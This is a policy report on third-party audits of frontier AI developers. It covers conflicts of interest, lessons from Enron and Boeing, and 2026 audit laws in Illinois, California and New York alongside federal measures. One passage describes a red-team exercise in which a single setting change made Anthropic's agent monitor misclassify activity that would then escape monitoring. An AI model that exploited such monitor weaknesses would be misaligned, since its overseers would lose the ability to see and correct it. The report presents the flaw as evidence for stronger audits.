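The experiment suggests that a good reputation and a professional certificate are not enough to keep an auditor honest, since the same firms behaved differently under different incentives. It also shows that the fee has to cover the work. Clustering could be a useful warning sign in AI as well. Outsiders should be suspicious if many reports put risks just under the level that triggers expensive safeguards, though one estimate just below a threshold, such as Anthropic's central estimate of slightly under two for its research speedup, proves nothing.

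Re-checking is harder to apply to AI audits. Two people can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same equipment and compare their figures with the same legal limit, but there is no equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model would sabotage its developer, and no agreed limit for the result. A second AI auditor would also need the same confidential access as the first, and the model might have changed in the meantime. Honest experts can disagree widely, so a bonus for matching a colleague's result might only teach auditors to agree with one another.

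However, a second auditor could recheck some parts of an AI audit, as with a pollution reading. They could check whether a filter was on, whether monitoring covered as many sessions as the developer claimed, or whether a test produced the same score again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could have another auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access. This would cost more and expose more secrets, but repeating a random selection of checks would cost much less than repeating every audit.

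Gujarat also had a larger audit market. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few organisations able to audit them. Choosing auditors at random offers less protection when only two or three are competent. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut pollution because they feared the regulator, so more honest AI audits might change little if nobody can act on the results.

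### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Financial auditing has kept the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned, in which the company pays its own auditor, but has added a system of oversight. The main reason for this oversight was the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in December 2001. Enron had used a network of partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

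Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. Enron's chief accounting officer had worked at Andersen. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Andersen staff later destroyed thousands of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and although the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, Andersen had already lost its business.

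Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the job of hiring and paying the auditor from the executives who prepare the accounts to a committee of independent directors. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years, and an audit firm generally cannot keep a client that has hired a member of its audit team into a top financial post within the past year. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt this.

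The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Audit firms must register with the board, which can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read the working papers and question the auditors. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board, so its inspectors don't depend on fees from the firms they inspect.

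The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These figures do not mean that the accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits because inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, auditors in a mature profession with detailed standards and regular inspections often fail to do enough work.

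Inspection of auditors probably still helps. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

But inspectors can face the same conflicts as auditors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An overseer of AI auditors would need to keep similar secrets, such as which tests it planned to repeat, and would recruit from an even smaller pool.

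### Boeing's delegated certification

A regulator can also delegate its checks to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers' employees to confirm that designs meet its rules, partly because those employees know the aircraft better than FAA staff do. From 2009, Boeing selected, paid and managed the members of a certification unit that acted on the FAA's behalf.

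Boeing's 737 MAX included new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA also delegated much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

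An investigation by the House transportation committee found that managers' influence over the certification unit was a serious problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the unit's individual members and forbids Boeing from interfering with their work.

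Boeing's unit was less independent than an outside AI auditor would be, so the comparison has limits. But the government delegated to Boeing because the company had expertise that the government lacked, and the same reason applies to AI. A regulator that leaves AI audits to private firms needs enough experts of its own to question the results and a reliable way to learn when a developer changes a system after the auditor has examined it.

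### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can influence the choice. A public body could also choose AI auditors for their skills instead of drawing lots. The main drawback of either method is lost expertise, since an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems and a badly matched one might never understand them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such settings, though that would also give auditors and employees more time to become friends.

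Under a pooled-fee system, developers would pay a levy and an independent body would pay the auditors. Someone would have to set the auditors' fee, and a low fee would lead to superficial audits. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI, but recommend more research before choosing a payment model. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits, but only of the risks they cover, which might not include a catastrophe.

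A simpler rule would cap how much an auditor can earn from one client. Brundage and colleagues mention limits in other industries of 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six signatories of the White House accord and did no other work would get about 17% of its income from each, exceeding either limit. It could comply by taking on other work, but that might distract it from the audits that matter most.

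Cooling-off periods would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends considering similar limits on joining competitors, to protect the developer's secrets. But people may avoid auditing if it delays a better-paid career, which would shrink the pool of recruits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks in an audit but not lead it.

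Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the quickest to introduce. A public register could list each auditor's clients, donors, shares and former employers. But the conflicts would remain, and readers would have to work out how much they matter. Brundage and colleagues would go further and bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. This may be difficult for former employees of private companies, who often cannot sell their shares quickly.

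Accreditation would help developers and governments identify competent auditors, and auditors could lose it for bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate, with additional certificates for subjects such as biosecurity. Such a scheme could also keep out capable newcomers and lock in methods that soon become outdated. Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, so accreditation offers little protection unless someone checks the auditors' work and punishes cheating.

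Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The government would approve its standards, it could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Such a body would probably take years of political effort to set up and have to compete with auditors for experts. Politicians could also weaken it later. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, though this provision did not become law.

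Disclosure and limits on share ownership could start immediately, but they resemble the rules that existed on paper in Gujarat more than the package of reforms that worked. The stronger remedies are to take the choice of auditor and control over payment away from the developer, and then to check the auditor's work. Developers could accept these remedies voluntarily, but reluctant ones would probably take part only if a law required it.

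### Who is qualified to do the work?

These remedies also need enough competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not cover.

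Accountancy and security firms could supply many more auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules on competence, conflicts of interest and quality control. For example, an assessor should not review safeguards it helped to design, and should explain what it left out so that customers do not mistake a narrow check for general approval. Desai also criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out its assessments.

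Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualification rules could bring it business. The profession is already adapting its products. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, have combined a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, so it has an interest in the wider market as well.

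Specialist evaluators reply that the worst risks are hard to see without deep technical access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to do this kind of work itself, and promotes its monitoring tool, Watcher, on the website where the paper appears.

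Two failures at Anthropic suggest that each side is partly right. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw this exposed. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so an accountant with a checklist would probably have missed it.

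An auditor with little knowledge of AI might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters by listing every platform and asking for evidence that the filters worked on each. Miles Brundage told Kahn that he favours "dream teams" of people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. Such a team would need one lead auditor responsible for the whole result, because otherwise each member could assume somebody else had checked the difficult part.

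Adding more auditors will not settle what they should measure. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that change slowly. Equally detailed rules for AI could be out of date within months, while vague ones would let developers look for an auditor who interprets them in the developer's favor.

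Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. An auditor would always have to show, for example, that a developer's monitoring catches dangerous behaviour, but could use new attacks each time. This seems sensible, but it leaves a great deal to the auditor's judgement, which makes it more important that the developer cannot choose the auditor.

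## What do American state laws require?

Illinois will soon require large AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, by an auditor they choose and pay. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit. In September, California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and its governor has since published proposals that would go much further than Illinois's law.

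### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's text applies the audit duty to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid the duty by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The operation count includes later rounds of training as well as the original one.

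The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An auditor would have no duty to look at discrimination, privacy or harm to children.

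From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft, and risks from models that only the company's staff use. The audit duty begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The first auditors may therefore have only a few months of legally required conduct to examine.

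The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework rules. That section also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them directly.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but needs no licence or state approval. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define what counts as a financial interest, limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client, or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs with that client. Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could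 audit the same plant, but that alone did not keep auditors honest.

The access clause is the strongest part of the law. It requires the developer to provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. METR could read the passages that Anthropic had cut from its public reports only because Anthropic agreed, whereas an Illinois auditor could insist on seeing them. But the clause does not mention interviewing staff, testing a model or examining its internal workings. The act also names nobody to settle disputes over access, such as one in which an auditor says it must repeat a test to know whether the developer ran it properly and the developer says the logs are enough.

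Developers may also, for security, require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises and restrict note-taking, copying and keeping materials. A ban on notes would make it much harder to compare hundreds of test logs.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, and describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

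Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must give its reasons for the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

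A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. A thorough audit, at level AAL-2, could cost more than the first fine by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so a company might save money by skipping it. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies more than the fine would.

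### A standard the developer writes

An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. The act lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but can set them as high as it likes. The developer in the earlier example followed its own rule but relied on a trial of only twenty novices. An Illinois auditor would still have to report that it had complied with its framework.

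The penalties may encourage developers to make weak promises, because the attorney general can also seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that replaces "would" with "may", as xAI did in several places in its policy in 2025, would have fewer promises it could be fined for breaking. But it would have to publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, so critics could at least object.

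The ban on misleading statements lets auditors examine the substance of a company's claims, because they must compare a statement with internal evidence to judge whether it is misleading. METR made this kind of comparison for Anthropic's August claim about how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic's wording would probably not have broken the Illinois rule, which excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published a low risk rating after its own experts had rejected it would have a much weaker defence.

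### What the state can read

The state may know less about a developer than the auditor does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the act provides for the attorney general to have access on request "with redactions".

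The attorney general could probably still demand the full report in an investigation or a lawsuit. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the state might sometimes have one. But the attorney general would need a reason to suspect a problem, and the main evidence would be a document the company had edited. The auditor has no duty to alert the state directly, even about a serious violation.

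### California's two kinds of auditor

California began by requiring safety frameworks but not independent audits. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish reports on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks, but a company could lawfully report that none were.

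The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors instead of developers. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. It would probably include a check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework, but it is less clear that it would include a review like METR's of whether a developer's argument about risk is sound.

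Auditors must list their qualifications and describe their methods when they register, but the state does not have to test their competence first. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois's law. Auditors may not review systems they helped to design, or use anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a material role at the developer in the matters under audit. Legislators weakened the restriction on working for audited companies. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

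The auditor gives its report to the company and must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for ten years. Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors keep, so it could be hard for one audit to satisfy both states.

The other law, SB 813, creates a more select category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO should therefore be able to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas a registered auditor might check only whether a company has the controls that the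 law requires. This makes IVOs suited to substantive audits, but no developer has to hire one.

A developer may pay an IVO market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result and the developer does not control the IVO's conclusions. The state can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses, under procedures that the agency still has to write. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but does not have to tell them what it found at any particular company.

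### What an audit does for a company in court

SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the legal analysis on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause can have little effect until the state identifies standards.

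LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill under which certification could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits involving a certified model. That would have given developers a much stronger incentive to undergo an audit, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people might have lost their claims because of a poor audit. Under the final wording, a plaintiff can still argue that the audit was too narrow or that the company ignored its findings.

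### Newsom's order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The original deadlines were January 2028 and January 2029. In the order, Newsom also asked experts to consider whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on site, and whether an IVO should verify the developers' frameworks and risk assessments.

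The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests and assess the largest developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. This would be a substantive audit against a public standard, and would fix the Illinois law's two main weaknesses.

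CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR had said auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. Under the plan, the state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough.

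Another proposal would let officials order a model shut down immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect in the meantime. An auditor's unredacted findings could be important evidence for such an order. That would give the findings more force than they have in Illinois, but it might make developers more cautious about what they show an auditor.

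None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal in it.

### Audit clauses that failed

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois will. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would have required developers to get an independent compliance audit every year from January 2026. The attorney general could have obtained the unredacted report on request. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

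Illinois later adopted much the same audit clause, including the rule about keeping the full report for five extra years, but dropped the attorney general's right to read the report. This change made the audit less useful to the state but may also have made the bill more acceptable to developers.

SB 53 originally required independent audits too, starting in 2030, which would have given developers four years' notice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that legislators removed this requirement, one of several changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

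New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed a similar course. An early version would have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish frameworks and report on risks and incidents. DLA Piper notes that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with $1 million in California, but that the RAISE Act lacks California's whistleblower protections. Without outside audits, employees who see a company break its framework could be an important source of evidence.

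Virginia's SB 384 directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effect it would have. A federal discussion draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed IVOs.

The table compares the enacted laws by the six parts of an audit right.

| Part | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
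|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A third party that the developer must hire | Nobody | Nobody; a developer may choose to hire an auditor |
| What the auditor may examine | Compliance with the framework, model reports and the ban on misleading statements | Nothing; the developer reports on itself | Whatever the developer and auditor agree |
| What triggers it | An annual duty from 2028 | No trigger for an audit | The developer's decision |
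| What access it carries | All reasonably necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | None | Whatever the developer grants; the auditor must report material gaps |
| Who receives the findings | The developer in full; the state and public with redactions | No audit findings exist | The developer |
| What happens on refusal | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, if the developer has no proper audit | No penalty for refusing an auditor | The auditor records the gap in its report |

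### Too early or too late?

Supporters of these laws argue that AI companies should not assess their own safety without outside checks, and that the federal government has left a gap. When he signed the Illinois act, Governor JB Pritzker complained that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, according to the Daily Herald. Senator Jerry McNerney's office makes a similar case for SB 813, which McNerney wrote, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Omidyar Network (2026), which makes grants and investments, supported both California laws as complementary.

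According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses trust one another's financial statements. At the same hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying that AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. Bennett warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed an earlier version of the bill.

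The Chamber has a point. Even the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, admit that there are not yet detailed criteria for judging frontier AI. A company could advertise that a registered auditor had approved its controls, and customers might assume that the state had vouched for the auditor's skill. To prevent this, the law requires a prominent notice on the register that California does not endorse anyone on it.

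But the lack of standards is a weaker argument against the Illinois audit. A compliance auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised before the profession agrees on how much risk is acceptable. Auditors also need clients to develop good methods, and voluntary demand has so far supported only a small field. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and saw California's laws as groundwork for later requirements.

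Cost is another objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the state's cost for an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets California set registration fees to cover the reasonable cost, but with few auditors to share it, each could face a large bill. Fees high enough to discourage small specialist firms would worsen the shortage of auditors.

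Companies that operate nationally also worry about having to satisfy many different state laws, and Skadden describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the definitions, duties and enforcement in the three states are nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard. The main exception is the Illinois audit. The developer must publish a redacted audit report, so people in other states will be able to read it too.

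### What New York City's audits produced

One American audit law for AI has been in force long enough to study. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The employer may still face a lawsuit under other laws.

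For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it has a decisive role, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test and do not have to publish their reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance".

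Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them. Published audits might therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is, even if every auditor calculated the ratios honestly.

The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years, partly because job applicants rarely know what software has assessed them. When the auditors made test calls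 about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three quarters of them.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its law uses revenue and computing power to determine which developers it covers, so a developer has less room to decide that the law does not apply to it than an employer judging how much a hiring score mattered. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone will be able to compare the list with the published reports and see which reports are missing.

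A poor audit will be harder to notice than a missing one. The city's department overlooked problems in documents that employers were supposed to post publicly, while the Illinois attorney general will have to judge technical reports with passages blacked out. Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering its act, so it could afford to hire experts to read the reports, but the act does not require it to.

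## Is the US government turning pledges into rules?

Federal law does not require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. The government has a voluntary accord and a procedure for examining new models, but it keeps the procedure's rules private. Bills in Congress would go much further than the accord, but neither chamber has passed any of them, and President Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves.

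### The accord and its first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

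The accord describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

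The external auditor therefore judges the company's controls against the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring to catch 80% of a model's attempts to access off-limits systems. An auditor could confirm that rate and report that the control works as intended. The accord does not specify whether missing the other 20% is acceptable.

The National Law Review points out that the accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors, and the board committee is not required to take any specific action when an auditor reports a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and its only statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

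The accord originally had no dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

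The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors will apply. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be applying standards it had helped write. Audits also have no completion deadline, so a company could meet every date without an auditor having examined anything. As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have announced its auditor.

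The task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could in principle fill these gaps. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and helps to run its working group on the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force starts work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility, and one of the leaders is building a system for reporting incidents. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting.

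### Early access and export controls

The government has put more pressure on developers through a less formal route. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Trump issued an executive order in early June 2026 asking AI companies for early access to their models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework, with access up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

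On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are laws that restrict which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

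In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would treat new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules stayed private, which displeased smaller developers. Companies cannot easily prepare for rules they have not seen, and large companies with regular access to officials have an advantage. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

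For a developer with a finished model, this is close to binding regulation. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks, a heavier penalty than any fine in the Illinois audit law. But it is not an audit system. Outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet, whether officials apply the same standard to every company, or whether they check a developer's claims or only run their own tests. A model's release shows that the government did not stop it, which is much weaker evidence of safety than a finding that the developer's safety case is sound.

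The government has reasons to act this way. Publishing every test could help a developer train its model to pass, and officials can use existing powers within days, while a new law takes years. But keeping particular tests secret is easier to justify than hiding the criteria for withdrawing a product or the procedure for challenging a withdrawal.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

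Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to write a public procedure into law. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to undergo audits twice a year. The auditors would have been independent verification organisations (IVOs), the kind of body California now plans to designate, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have certified them.

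The draft would also have banned states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that this ban could have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators in 42 states also opposed the ban in a letter.

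Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two kinds of audit and assigns them by developer size.

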